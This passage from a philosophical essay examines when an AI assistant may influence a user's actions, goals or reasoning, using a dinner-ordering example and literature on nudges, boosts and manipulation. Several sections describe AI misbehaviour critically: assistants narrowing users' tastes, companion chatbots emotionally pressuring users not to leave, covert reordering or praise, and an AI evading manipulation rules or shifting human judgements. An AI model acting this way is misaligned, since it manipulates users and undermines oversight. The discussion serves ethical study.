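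The policymaker may boost if nudges fail in situations where it and the person want the same thing, because it then needs her to be competent. It will do so only if those situations matter enough to it, or if it cares little enough about the future. Hertwig and Ryall also consider a policymaker that serves for three rounds and earns a bonus if the person's results are acceptable overall. This policymaker always nudges in the first round. Later it boosts only if poor results have put a large enough bonus at risk. As long as the person happens to do well, it keeps nudging her against her interests.

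A policymaker whose nudges work against a person's goals may sincerely believe that it is improving his life. In one example, an elderly patient wants conventional medicine only for life-threatening illness, while the policymaker wants him to have it for a milder bowel disease and to avoid it for cancer. Without intervention, the patient chooses correctly by his own standards 90% of the time. A boost raises this to 95%, and the policymaker's nudges reduce it to 10%.

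A company that runs an assistant fits the model in some respects. If it earns a commission on noodles, it has a reason not to teach Nadia about monthly totals, though it might be willing to teach her to read a blood test. A customer who can cancel has some power over the company, but only once she notices that she is doing badly. The model fits poorly in other respects, because customers can learn from friends, a rival could advertise an assistant that teaches, and someone who has learned to budget may still tap the first dish on the list. Real boosts also take time and money, which gives a company another reason not to offer them.

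Hertwig and Ryall's result is a proof about incentives and does not measure what any company does, but it is still awkward for supporters of boosts. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Boosting decision-making skills* recommends boosts partly because businesses design food and social media to exploit people, and nudges often give no lasting protection. The companies that profit most from exploiting people would have the least reason to offer them boosts, so schools, public bodies or independent developers might have to provide them instead.

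### Assistants that ask questions

An assistant could also ask questions instead of making recommendations. In 2020, the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a "Socratic assistant" of this kind for moral decisions. It would use conversation to test the user's own judgement, for instance by checking its factual support and logic, and would leave the conclusion to the user. Lara and Deckers rejected systems that decide for the user, as well as systems that work out what follows from the user's stated values.

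Questions depend on the user's cooperation more than most boosts do, because nothing happens until the user answers. But they also direct the user's attention. "What else could you do with £160?" draws Nadia's attention to saving, and "Which dinners did you enjoy most this month?" draws it to pleasure. If an assistant asked only the first, it would be steering her while appearing to let her think. It could instead ask both, or ask what she would like to consider.

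Questioning may also fail to build competence. Nadia might answer the assistant's questions well every afternoon and still be no better at choosing without it. Only trials that take the assistant away can show whether people have learned to question themselves.

### What the assistant should do for Nadia

On this view, the assistant should offer Nadia the lesson in judging her dinners a month at a time, tell her what it is for, and accept a refusal. It should then list the dishes alphabetically or in another order that isn't meant to steer her. It may offer to teach her to read a nutrition label. It must not use exercises that make her future health feel more important to her unless she understands their likely effect and wants it.

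Nadia asked the assistant to order her dinners, though, and she may not want to become good at ordering them herself. Sunstein argues in *The Ethics of Nudging* that some nudges let people save their limited time and attention for what matters most to them. An assistant that answered every request for dinner with a lesson would use up the attention she hoped to save. A sensible supporter of boosts would have the assistant offer lessons where the skill is useful often or the stakes are high, and order most dinners without one.

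Nadia might take the lesson and then ask the assistant to put cheap dishes first, so she needn't think about it again. Supporters of boosts can accept this. Bovens says that Hertwig and colleagues themselves promote an app that people install to stop their own mindless scrolling, and that they count such self-nudging as a boost. Bovens doubts that labels like "boost" settle whether an intervention is acceptable, and adds that a person can also license somebody else to do the nudging. The reordered list would then be a tool Nadia had chosen, and the assistant would need to restore the original order if she changed her mind.

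## The view that an assistant may also help change goals

Teachers, friends and therapists change what people care about, and people often thank them for it later. A boy who takes up the violin to please his parents may come to love it because of a good teacher. Hardly anyone thinks the teacher should have kept to the boy's original goals. If people may influence one another's goals in this way, a rule that forbids an assistant from doing so needs a reason specific to assistants.

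The rule also protects whatever goals a person has now. Some people are trying to outgrow theirs, and others want little because they have never had much.

### Learning to care about something

People sometimes work to acquire a value that they don't yet fully grasp. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration in *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018). One of her examples is about two students in a music class, whom Katsafanas names Brad and Jane in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (2019). Brad only wants a good grade. Jane wants the grade too, but she would refuse any shortcut that didn't make her better at appreciating music. She doesn't love music yet, and has to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. She can't quite say what she hopes to get out of the class.

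Callard adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Galen Strawson about whether anyone can do what Jane is attempting. If her new love of music follows from values she already has, she is only working out what she cared about all along. If it doesn't, it came from luck or outside influence, and she did not bring it about. Callard answers that Jane takes her standard from the person she is trying to become. She has a rough idea of what a music lover hears, knows it is rough, and keeps correcting it. *Proleptic Reasons* (Callard 2016) argues that such a person acts on a special kind of reason, which responds to a value she can't yet fully appreciate.

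Means paternalism works well for someone who already knows what he wants. Callard discusses an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since his teens and finally left Wall Street for clown school. An assistant could have helped him with practical steps such as the application form. Jane, who is learning to appreciate music, needs help with the goal itself. A patient who is sure she wants to be cured can leave the treatment to her doctor, but nobody else can appreciate music for Jane, and she isn't yet certain that she wants to appreciate it. She relies on people who already love music, and relies on them less as she learns. Callard says that such helpers "assist, rather than substitute for, the activity of the agent herself".

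Katsafanas doubts that acquiring a new value requires a special kind of reason. He once hated running but liked being outdoors, clearing his head and having a challenge. He deliberately set out to enjoy running itself, and in time he did. He thinks he had ordinary reasons to run at each stage, and only their balance changed. If he is right, a means paternalist could have coached him because running got him outdoors, but she could not have aimed to make him love running. That limit seems too strict, since he had that aim himself. The case for helping people acquire new values requires only that people do this deliberately, and Callard and Katsafanas agree that they do.

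The argument is weaker for Nadia because she has never mentioned her health, whereas Jane signed up for a class. Callard accepts that aspiration can begin by accident, at a concert or among new friends, so somebody may have to introduce Nadia to the idea. After that, though, she has to do the work herself. Drifting into liking lentils because they are always at the top of the list would not count as aspiration.

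### Goals that come from having too little

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fox to criticise the idea that a just society simply gives people what they want. By that standard, the fox loses nothing when it is kept from the grapes. But it thinks they are sour only because it can't have them, so its indifference is a poor reason to keep them out of reach. Elster called such wants adaptive preferences. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that he meant an unconscious process, not a decision to make the best of things.

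In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She has written about women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme encouraged them to question their conditions, they apparently felt no anger, because they knew no other way to live. An assistant that served only the goals these women expressed would have helped them carry dirty water more efficiently rather than get clean water.

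Outsiders who decide which preferences are adaptive may mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a damaged one. The philosopher Serene Khader tries to limit this risk with a three-part test. A preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and might change if she were to examine it and experience better conditions. Khader also assumes that people generally want to flourish, so a suspect preference is a reason to talk to the person but doesn't justify overruling her.

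*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's general approach but argues that the label covers several different states of mind, and warns that changing people's values has drawbacks. For example, a woman who stays in a bad marriage because she would otherwise lose her home may want something better but see no way to get it. She needs money or a lawyer, and if an assistant worked on her values instead, she might end up in the same marriage and more miserable.

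Ordinary people are also reluctant to treat acceptance of a bad situation as a defect. *Adaptive Preferences* surveyed people about a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often thought that she had adapted to her situation, but they tended to see her attitude as rational, free and a reflection of who she was. They may be wrong, but an assistant that has only a few lines of text is no better placed to judge.

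Nothing suggests that Nadia's indifference to her health comes from deprivation. But suppose she said vegetables were for other people, because her family could never afford them. The assistant would then have a reason to tell her what vegetables cost now and ask whether she still felt that way.

### Staying in charge of the change

Ammann (2023) argues in *1. Premise one* that human values are malleable, and draws out the consequences for AI in a series of posts, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. The main claim is that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The second part of this claim is a reason not to limit an assistant to serving existing goals. If Nadia's assistant kept filling her list with the dishes she liked last year, it could stop her tastes from changing when they otherwise would have.

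Ammann judges a change by how it comes about, and asks whether the person directs the process and can slow, stop or reverse it. Three people in the series come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley watches more and more jazz videos because a recommender system keeps offering them. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not, though both end up with the same taste. Finley's is in between, because nobody forced him to watch but he didn't set out to change his taste.

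The test may be too strict for some choices. Becoming a parent changes what people care about, and nobody can stop halfway, yet people may reasonably choose it. The test is more useful for an assistant that runs every day, because the user can usually stop if they notice what is happening.

In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann worries about assistants that have to guess what people want. Suppose Nadia orders noodles on 60% of evenings and tries something else on the rest. An assistant that always predicts noodles is right 60% of the time. If it shows her fewer new dishes until she orders noodles on 90% of evenings, its prediction is right 90% of the time, although it has learned nothing about her. It has made her tastes poorer without anyone intending it, and she may not notice. A commenter on the post replies that most recommender systems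 optimize only for the next click, which can make people less predictable, and that the greater danger comes from systems trained to pursue longer-term results.

The commenter suggests judging an assistant's actions by the values the person would have had without it. This standard would protect Nadia from the narrowing, but the commenter concedes that it could also block good changes that wouldn't happen without the assistant. Whether her earlier or later values should decide such cases is a separate dispute.

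### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing is a method counsellors use to influence what people want while leaving the decision to them. The psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983, after working with problem drinkers, and developed it further with Stephen Rollnick. A drinker tends to defend his drinking when a counsellor argues that he should stop, so the counsellor tries to get him to give his own reasons for stopping.

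The counsellor listens until the client trusts her, and then they agree on what to talk about. She draws out his reasons for changing with open questions and repeats the important parts back to him. A standard question is how important the change is to him on a scale from 0 to 10. If he says 4, she asks why he didn't say 1. She doesn't ask why he didn't say 8, because he would answer with reasons to carry on drinking. They make a plan only when he seems ready for one.

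Suppose Nadia agrees to talk about food and health, and gives health a 4. When the assistant asks why she didn't choose 1, she says noodles make her sleepy and she would like to keep up with her niece. These are her own reasons, but talking about them may make them matter more to her. On the earlier figures, she would switch to the curry once a healthy dinner was worth more than £2 to her, without learning anything new about either dish. This is influence on her goals, even if the assistant never gave an opinion.

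Miller and Rollnick recognise that the method steers people, and they restrict its use. A counsellor may steer a client towards drinking less if he came for help with his drinking. For a choice such as whether to donate a kidney or have a child, they advise her to stay neutral and explore both sides equally. If she and the client disagree about what would be good for him, she should say so and renegotiate what they are working on. They also say that steering becomes less appropriate the more she has invested in a particular outcome, and that she should not steer at all if she also has coercive power over the client. An assistant that earns a commission on curry should therefore not ask Nadia why she didn't say 1.

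### When honest persuasion is paternalistic

Some critics object to persuasion even when every reason given is honest. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, discusses an example by the philosopher George Tsai. Claire is deciding between law school and graduate study in philosophy, and her father Peter bombards her with arguments for law. The arguments may be good, and she may be rational to accept them. But she has to deal with her father's pressure as well as the arguments, and she loses the chance to think the choice through for herself. McKenna adds the example of a doctor who keeps recommending a device to a patient with a chronic illness. The doctor knows the device works, but has never had to live with it. Similarly, Nadia's assistant may know a lot about salt but very little about how a bowl of noodles comforts her after a bad day.

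Tsai argues in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* that people resent paternalism because it implies that they can't look after themselves and because it intrudes on decisions that belong to them. *Identity Threat* ranks three abilities by how central they are to a person's sense of herself. The most central is recognising which options are worth considering, followed by choosing among them and then carrying out the choice. Each depends on the one before. On this account, influence on goals looks especially intrusive, because interfering with someone's sense of what is worth pursuing is more serious than getting in the way of a single action.

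This is a good argument for treating goals with more care, but it applies only to interference, such as Peter trying to get Claire to stop considering philosophy. A teacher who helps Jane hear how a symphony fits together is instead adding to what she can recognise as worth pursuing.

*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees with Tsai that honest persuasion can be disrespectful, but says that it is wrong when it goes against the person's will. On that account, Peter could have avoided much of the problem by asking Claire whether she wanted his opinion. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, defends persuasion as an essential way of recognising someone as a rational person, and argues that keeping quiet out of distrust for them can itself be paternalistic. If the assistant had good evidence that Nadia's diet was dangerous and said nothing in case she took it badly, it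 would be treating her as too fragile for the truth. These replies justify telling her once and asking whether she wants to hear more, but not a daily campaign, which software could keep up for years.

### Users with opposed values

An assistant may serve one person who lives for good food and another who fasts for religious reasons. Liberal philosophers such as John Rawls argue that a state should not favour one idea of the good life over another, since people who reasonably disagree all have to live under the same state. Unlike a state, a company has customers who can leave, but its assistant can still influence many people at once. If an assistant with 100 million users moved 1% of them in the same direction, it would change the values of a million people, whereas a friend who changes someone's mind affects one person, who has other friends.

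Values tied to a person's identity need particular care. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, assumes that people hold many political beliefs for personal reasons, such as belonging to a group, but take pride in having reasoned their way to them. Marshall argues that a persuader is insensitive if they ignore the personal reasons, insulting if they bring them up, and manipulative if they covertly appeal to them. Marshall still thinks persuasion can be justified overall, and that a person's fully informed consent may remove the disrespect.

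A neutral assistant can still help people change their goals. It could help one user learn to appreciate fasting and another French cooking, as long as it gave both the same help and favoured neither goal. Neutrality is harder to reconcile with the argument from deprivation, because nobody can believe that the women in Andhra Pradesh were owed something better and also be neutral between malnutrition and having enough to eat. Neutrality is more convincing for choices between decent ways of life, such as Nadia's choice between noodles and lentils.

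### What a friend has and an assistant lacks

Tsai thinks that a friend may sometimes hide your cigarettes without being asked, when a stranger may not. He attributes this to the friends' shared history and the trust between two people who have let each other see their weaknesses, rather than to your consent or the friend's better knowledge of you. A stranger who knew everything about you would still lack that history and trust. Tsai also notes that receiving help can put someone in a lower position, which matters less when the two people depend on each other.

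If Nadia's oldest friend nags her about her heart, Nadia can nag back about the friend's smoking. The assistant may know about Nadia's debts and her father's heart attack, but it has nothing comparable at stake in their relationship. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that distance can make paternalism less objectionable, because a general law doesn't single anyone out. That defence hardly applies to a personal assistant, which acts on detailed information about one user.

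A supporter of the permissive view can reply that therapists and teachers don't confide in their clients and pupils either. They are still allowed to help people change, partly because people come to them for that and partly because professional rules restrain them. How far an assistant can claim a similar role depends on the rules it works under. It lacks a friend's shared history with Nadia, so it isn't entitled to press her uninvited, but it may help if she asks.

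### Nadia's heart

In the best version of this view, the assistant may bring up health as long as it does so openly. It may tell Nadia that the curry is better for her heart and ask whether she wants it to take that into account when it makes the list. If she says no, it should not bring it up again unless something important changes, such as a warning from her doctor.

She might instead say that she wishes she cared more about her health. A strict means paternalist would have to decide whether this counts as a goal she already has. Under the permissive view, the assistant can start helping. It could tell her that it is going to ask about her reasons, then ask what she would miss about the noodles and what she might gain. It could suggest dinner with a friend who enjoys cooking healthy food, since she may learn more from one meal there than from a month of messages. If she wants encouragement,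 it may send her the story about the person who changed their diet at forty. It should prompt her less as she finds dishes she likes, and she can end the arrangement at any time.

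## The view that the method of influence matters and the level does not

The permissive view lets an assistant influence Nadia's goals only if it is open about what it is doing, accepts a refusal and stops when she asks. Perhaps only conditions like these matter. If so, an assistant that met them could influence her goals as freely as her actions, and one that broke them would wrong her even if it only got her to order a different dinner.

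### Sorting influences by type

Sims and Müller (2018) argue in *Nudge versus Boost: A Distinction without a Normative Difference* that classifying a policy as a boost is not enough to show that it is permissible. They consider two ways of distinguishing boosts from nudges, by typical examples and by causal mechanism, and conclude that neither can settle what is permissible without circular reasoning.

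Classifying influences by their resemblance to examples could become circular. A statistics lesson is a typical boost and a cafeteria layout is a typical nudge. An assistant that shows Nadia every price as a monthly total resembles the lesson because it informs her, but it also resembles the cafeteria layout because it changes what catches her eye. Someone might choose between the two labels by asking whether the monthly totals respect her autonomy. But the label would then depend on a moral judgment, so it could not be evidence for that judgment.

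Descriptions of mechanisms can also carry moral judgements. Saying that nudges exploit weaknesses while boosts build competence already criticises nudges. A neutral description might be that people often choose by quick rules of thumb, and that an intervention changes the choices those rules produce. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) suggests that without the moral language, "nudging" and "boosting" may be the same sort of influence. Hertwig and colleagues still maintain that boosts are more compatible with respect for human agency. That could be true of most boosts, but each one would need to be judged on its merits.

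Sorting influence by level avoids the circle, because anyone can describe without moral terms what a piece of software was built to change directly. But it takes a further argument to show that the level affects whether the influence is permissible. One such argument is that goals are central to who a person is, so nobody should change them without her participation. Requiring participation, however, is a condition on method. An honest conversation about Nadia's health could meet it, while a trick that changed only tonight's order would not.

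### Three tests of method

Bovens proposed a transparency test in 2009 under which a watchful person should be able to detect each nudge as it happens. A company's general announcement that it uses nudges isn't enough. Douglas's *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* cites a field experiment at a railway station that made healthy food more prominent. Only 3 of 91 people exposed to the nudge could identify it afterwards. The nudge worked equally well whether or not the researchers disclosed their motives.

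This is encouraging for honest designers, since disclosing a nudge does not seem to weaken it, but less so for anyone who hoped that disclosure would protect people. The result does not show whether the customers who knew about the nudge were happy to go along with it or whether knowing gave them no more control.

The philosopher Yashar Saghai requires that a person be able to resist a nudge easily. It is easy to scroll past the curry, but not to answer "Are you sure?" four times before ordering noodles. But being able to resist is of little use to someone who never thinks of doing so. Parmer adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has directly tested whether seeing a reason to choose differently stops a nudge from working.

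A third test is whether the influence offers reasons to capacities that can respond to them. Levy, in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, extends his defence of "nudges to reason" by arguing that well-designed nudges in general pass this test. If so, refusing to nudge can threaten autonomy, because it withholds good reasons for acting. On this account, an assistant that shuffled the menu to avoid influencing Nadia would be hiding a useful recommendation from her.

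Andreas Schmidt defends nudges with a different account of rationality. He holds that a way of deciding, even a quick and unconscious one, is rational in a given environment to the extent that it reliably achieves the person's ends there, given her psychology. If Nadia picks whatever catches her eye, an assistant that makes the right dish catch her eye has made her way of choosing more rational. Douglas points out that this answers two separate complaints: that nudges work through irrational processes, and that they leave people less rational than they would have been. The first could be true without the second if a nudge merely redirected a bias that would have operated anyway.

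### What happens when someone is nudged

On Parmer's account of nudging, people are disposed to decide by rules of thumb, such as taking the first option that is good enough. A nudge is a feature of the situation that makes it possible to use such a rule. A person is nudged when something triggers the rule, and performs a nudged action if the rule then leads her to act.

When Nadia reads a list of dishes from the top, she can follow a simple rule and take the first one that is good enough. If the curry is near the top and she thinks it will do, this triggers the rule, and if she orders it, that is a nudged action. But she can be nudged without ordering it, perhaps because she remembers that she had curry yesterday.

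Parmer uses this gap between being nudged and acting to answer critics who think that nudged people lose control of their deliberation. A rule of thumb can be a good one for someone with little time or information, and she still reasons well if she can drop it when she sees a reason to. Nadia might drop hers because she expects the best dish to be far better than the first acceptable one, or because she suspects that whoever arranged the list was looking after somebody else's interests.

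Parmer derives three conditions for a responsible nudge. It should rely on a rule that works well in the situation, the person's own view of what matters should help trigger the rule, and she should be able to override the rule if she sees good reason to choose differently. Ballot papers illustrate the second condition. Candidates listed first often gain a few extra votes. If some voters are simply picking the first name, they are following a rule that most of them would reject if they thought about it.

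But an influence can meet all three conditions and still be manipulative. Parmer imagines a grocer who puts high-profit snacks by the entrance and better snacks, at about the same price, by the tills. Customers take the first snack that looks good enough. They use a sensible rule and their own tastes, and could walk on if they saw a reason to. The grocer relies on them to reason well, and the trick works best on customers who are content with their own motives, because they have no wish to stop acting on them.

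If the method of influence is what matters, the method has to include the influencer's purpose. An assistant might list the noodles first because Nadia loves them or because it earns a commission on them. The list would look the same either way, and she might reason about it equally well.

### The thirst drug

Douglas raises a harder problem with two cases set in a prison cafeteria. In the first, staff put the healthiest food at eye level. In the second, the room is cool and the prisoners drink too little, so staff spray the air with a hormone that causes thirst. The body produces the same hormone when it is dehydrated. Some prisoners then take a cup of water they would otherwise have left. In both cases, staff tell the prisoners what they are doing and why, but the prisoners have nowhere else to eat.

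The spray seems a poor way to treat a rational person, yet it does well on the tests. Staff announce it, and although nobody can avoid breathing it in, anyone can refuse the water. By Schmidt's standard, responding to thirst is rational because it usually serves people's ends, and the drug makes that response serve them better in a cold room.

A defender of nudges might reply that the drug works through the body rather than the mind. But speech works through the body too, since it has to vibrate the listener's eardrums. The prisoners might also think carefully about their new thirst before deciding whether to drink, so the process can end in reasoning.

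A more promising reply is that the drug gives the prisoners no reason to eat spinach. Staff give them a reason when they say that spinach is full of vitamins or offer extra time in the games room for choosing it. But putting spinach at eye level may not give them one, so this reply may also count against ordinary nudges.

Levy answers that people treat a prominent option as a recommendation. Douglas doubts that this amounts to recognising a recommendation. Someone who assumed that every receipt on the ground was a tip to visit the shop that issued it would occasionally be right, but only by luck. If prominent food sells equally well whether or not people know why it is prominent, they are probably responding to its position rather than to advice.

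Levy could say instead that a nudge gives a reason if people's response to it depends on whether they have that reason. But then the spray could give reasons too, since it might work best on the most dehydrated prisoners, who have the most reason to drink.

Douglas's argument means that defenders of nudging must either find another difference between the two cases or accept that the spray treats the prisoners as rational and deny that this is a problem. They could still object to the spray on other grounds, such as the prisoners' right to bodily integrity, which Douglas mentions. That right might be enough to condemn the spray, but it doesn't help in judging software, which puts nothing into anyone's body.

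A more useful distinction for an assistant is whether the person can dispute what influences her. If the assistant says the curry is cheap, Nadia can check the price or answer that she would rather pay more. She can't argue with a feeling of thirst or with the position of a dish. Unlike a cafeteria shelf, an assistant can explain its suggestions, and by this stricter test it treats her better by telling her why the curry is worth considering than by silently reordering the menu.

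### Six cases

The table gives an open and a covert influence on Nadia's dinners at each level.

| Level | Open influence | Covert influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The assistant puts the curry first and tells her it did so to save her money | It makes the noodles page load slowly so that she gives up |
| Goal | It argues once that her health deserves more weight, and gives its reasons | It works stories about heart attacks into small talk on evenings when she is tired |
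| Reasoning | It offers a lesson in judging dinners by the month and explains what the lesson is for | It praises her for quick decisions until she stops comparing dishes |

All three covert influences wrong Nadia, even if she ends up healthier or richer. The slow page doesn't affect her goals or her reasoning, but she would be right to feel cheated if she found out. The open influences seem acceptable, as long as the assistant is honest and accepts a refusal. So the method is a better guide than the level to which of these six influences are acceptable.

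The praise is the least obvious of the covert cases, because Nadia reads every word of it. She doesn't know that the assistant praises her only when she decides quickly, or that the praise is meant to stop her comparing. Researchers have studied this kind of influence less carefully than the placement of food. Piedrahita and Vermaire (2025), in *Nudging for judging that p*, observe that philosophers had begun to apply the idea of a nudge to beliefs without much attention to how it carries over from behaviour. They discuss how such nudges relate to knowledge, autonomy and the giving of reasons.

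But the two columns differ in more than openness. The slow page wears down Nadia's patience, and the stories exploit her tiredness. Companion chatbots, which play a friend or partner, provide a case of open pressure.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A GPT model played the user. After the chatbot had replied four times, the researchers sent it a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded its answer. They collected 200 answers from each app and sorted the manipulative tactics into six kinds. In some answers, the chatbot implied that it would be hurt if the user left. In others, it pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye. Because software played the user, these 1,200 answers are evidence of what the apps do but not of how people react.

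These appeals can be wrong even though they target only an action, staying a little longer, and the user can read every word. Among friends, not walking out on somebody who is upset is a good rule. An app that displays hurt to keep a customer online applies that rule where it no longer serves its purpose, so it fails the first of Parmer's conditions. If the user's leaving hurts nobody, the appeal also rests on a falsehood.

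Knowing that the friend is a chatbot may not protect people much. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that these systems invite people to experience their output as if it came from someone with intentions. People can respond this way without believing that the system is conscious.

A means paternalist would also condemn the appeals, because they work against the user's own goal of leaving. But this objection depends on whose goal the influence serves, so it would not apply to a similar appeal that got a user to take medicine she wanted to take. That appeal would target an action just as directly, and it would still be dishonest.

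### One honest argument at three levels

One way to test whether the level matters is to vary it while keeping the method the same. In each case, the assistant sends Nadia one honest message with its reasons, doesn't repeat it, and loses nothing if she ignores it. The message might argue that she should order the curry tonight (an action), compare months instead of evenings (her reasoning), or care more about her health (a goal).

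She can check the first argument against the prices and her wish to save, and the second by working through a month of dinners. The third is harder to check. If the assistant says that better health would help her keep up with her niece, it appeals to something she already values and treats health only as a means. If it says that health is worth having for its own sake, it may run out of premises she accepts. It could then describe what good health is like and hope she comes to see the appeal. Honest people do this too, as when a teacher plays a symphony for a class, but it is not quite the same method as giving her an argument she can check.

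Under Schmidt's standard, a way of deciding is judged by how well it achieves a person's ends, so the standard also can't show whether an influence has improved the ends themselves. The view that only method matters therefore needs some other account of what makes a change in a person's final goals good.

A trivial goal makes the comparison fairer. Arguing once, honestly, that coriander is worth learning to like would hardly need more justification than advising someone to order the curry. Some people disagree. A commenter on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, imagines someone else altering the commenter's preferences so that they enjoyed salads more than they now enjoy burgers. The commenter would probably agree to the change but would want to be asked first, whereas they think honesty is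 enough for advice that only improves their predictions.

People can reasonably want protection from direct changes to their preferences, but honest argument has to persuade them, and they can reject it. If an assistant uses only honest argument, the level it tries to influence makes little difference to whether it wrongs the person. The level does affect how well the method works, since argument is often a weak way to change final goals. An assistant set on changing those goals would therefore have more reason to try a less legitimate method.

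### Whether counsel differs from manipulation at all

Byrnes doubts that good influence differs from bad in any principled way, as every test so far assumes. He thinks people count someone as manipulated when they trace his action to another person's free will instead of his own. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people regard the press as Bob's doing. This treats the will as having no causes, but a person's deepest desires depend on biology, surroundings and other people. Even the wish for lunch depends partly on a hormone from an empty stomach.

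Byrnes concludes that the better someone can predict a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether they are manipulating that person. He adds that the word people choose for this kind of influence often just expresses whether they approve of it. People who are good at changing what others want tend to call what they do inspiration or counsel.

The fact that desires have outside causes does not show that the method of influence is irrelevant. A witness's belief about a car crash has outside causes whether she saw the crash or a lawyer coached her, but it still matters which of these happened. One commenter similarly notes that deception can be described without mentioning free will: one party spreads falsehoods, the other forms false beliefs and acts on them, and the first gets what it wanted.

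Byrnes's practical worry is harder to answer. He wants a definition precise enough to restrain an AI far more capable than people. If such an AI were determined to bring about some result but forbidden to manipulate anyone, it would have a reason to look for kinds of influence the ban didn't cover. A rough distinction that works well enough between friends might not rule these out.

Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, suggested as a stopgap that an AI should avoid changing people's values from what they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even true information changes what people want. Harms replied that he meant final goals. Under his rule, the AI could tell someone that a shop was closed, which would change their plans, but it shouldn't tell them intense stories about the suffering of pigs to make them care more about pigs. Byrnes then allowed that he might have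 overstated his objection, though he doesn't know how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he studies. Harms admits that his rule would also discourage harmless conversations about the history of philosophy.

An AI could instead avoid large effects, on the grounds that changing someone's goals has unusually many consequences. But plain facts, such as a medical diagnosis, can also have many consequences. Or the AI could learn from people's own judgements of which conversations are good and which are manipulative. Byrnes fears that it might then gradually shift those judgements until people approved of its plans.

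The fix that best fits ordinary intuitions is for the assistant to give people relevant information without trying to influence what they end up wanting. Byrnes rejects this because he wants AI to explain difficult and surprising truths, and he doesn't think it could do that without caring whether the listener understood. Because beliefs affect desires, an AI that influences people's beliefs also influences their desires to some extent.

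One commenter has a good answer to this, which is that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, without aiming for any particular conclusion. If somebody understood an argument and still dismissed it, the AI wouldn't try to persuade them some other way. Nadia's assistant could make sure she knew that the noodles cost £160 more a month, and stop there. The answer is less clear for final goals. Jane, the music student, can't fully understand what is good about a symphony without starting to care about it, so a teacher who aims to help her understand it is also aiming to change what she values.

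Another commenter suggests checking whether the outcome depends on the listener. An AI that wanted everybody to want pink ponies would adapt its arguments to each person, including people who hate horses, until they all did. An observer could predict the result without knowing who was listening. Honest advice, by contrast, leads different people to different choices. An assistant would fail this test if its customers all came to value health above pleasure, whatever they had cared about before.

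The test works less well for reasoning. A good arithmetic teacher brings every pupil to the same answer, and nobody suspects manipulation. If all of Nadia's fellow customers learned to add up a month of dinners correctly, that would only show that the lesson worked. So even a test of method may have to apply differently to goals and to reasoning.

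## The view that the person's own authorisation decides

On the fifth view, an assistant may influence a person's actions, goals or reasoning if she has authorised it, and otherwise wrongs her. An assistant can be open, honest and easy to resist, and still influence Nadia in a way she never agreed to. This was the objection of the commenter who might have welcomed a new taste for salads but wanted to be asked first.

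A surgeon who operates with the patient's consent does her no wrong, but the same operation without consent may be assault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes the underlying claim that a person has authority over her own life, so other people's power over it is illegitimate unless she authorises it. Unlike a surgeon removing an appendix, an assistant that changes what Nadia wants may also change what she is willing to permit, so defenders of this view need to explain when a desire, or a permission, is really hers.

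### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential answer in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as the wish to stop craving cigarettes. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert, 2009) discusses Frankfurt's example of a drug addict who will take his drug whatever he thinks about it, but who is content to be moved by his craving. Frankfurt holds that this man has made the desire his own, whereas an addict who hates her craving and takes a stand against it is moved by a desire that is in an important sense not hers. Ted, who wished he had never started smoking, resembles the second addict, and his contented neighbour resembles the first.

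Frankfurt says the person must want the desire to be the one she acts on, and not only want to have it. He calls this a second-order volition. Someone could, out of curiosity, want to feel a runner's craving for a run without wanting to go out and run.

Frankfurt was writing about free will, but philosophers of autonomy took up his idea. Gerald Dworkin (1981) argued in *The Concept of Autonomy* that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them and have come to do so by an acceptable procedure. He later dropped the explicit requirement of identification, partly because of an objection about what "identifying" means. If it means admitting that a desire is part of oneself, a miserable addict can do that. If it means approving of the desire, people seem to lose their autonomy whenever they act on a trait they dislike, such as a short temper.

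On Frankfurt's theory, the origin of a desire doesn't matter. If Nadia came to like lentils because they were always at the top of the list, but is glad on reflection that she likes them, the taste is hers.

### Who endorses the endorsement?

Suppose Nadia wants noodles and also wants to stop wanting them. The second desire might come from a magazine that made her ashamed of eating. If a third desire must endorse it before it can represent her, a fourth must endorse the third, and so on. If it needs no endorsement, it is unclear why it has more authority than her desire for noodles.

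Frankfurt replied that the series can end in a "decisive commitment" to one of the first-order desires. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Gary Watson objected that stopping there is arbitrary unless the person has a reason to stop. Frankfurt later explained that a commitment is decisive when the person makes it without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. Other critics doubt that people have to be so undivided to govern themselves. Someone who grew up with two conflicting traditions may never commit wholly to either, yet she still seems to govern herself.

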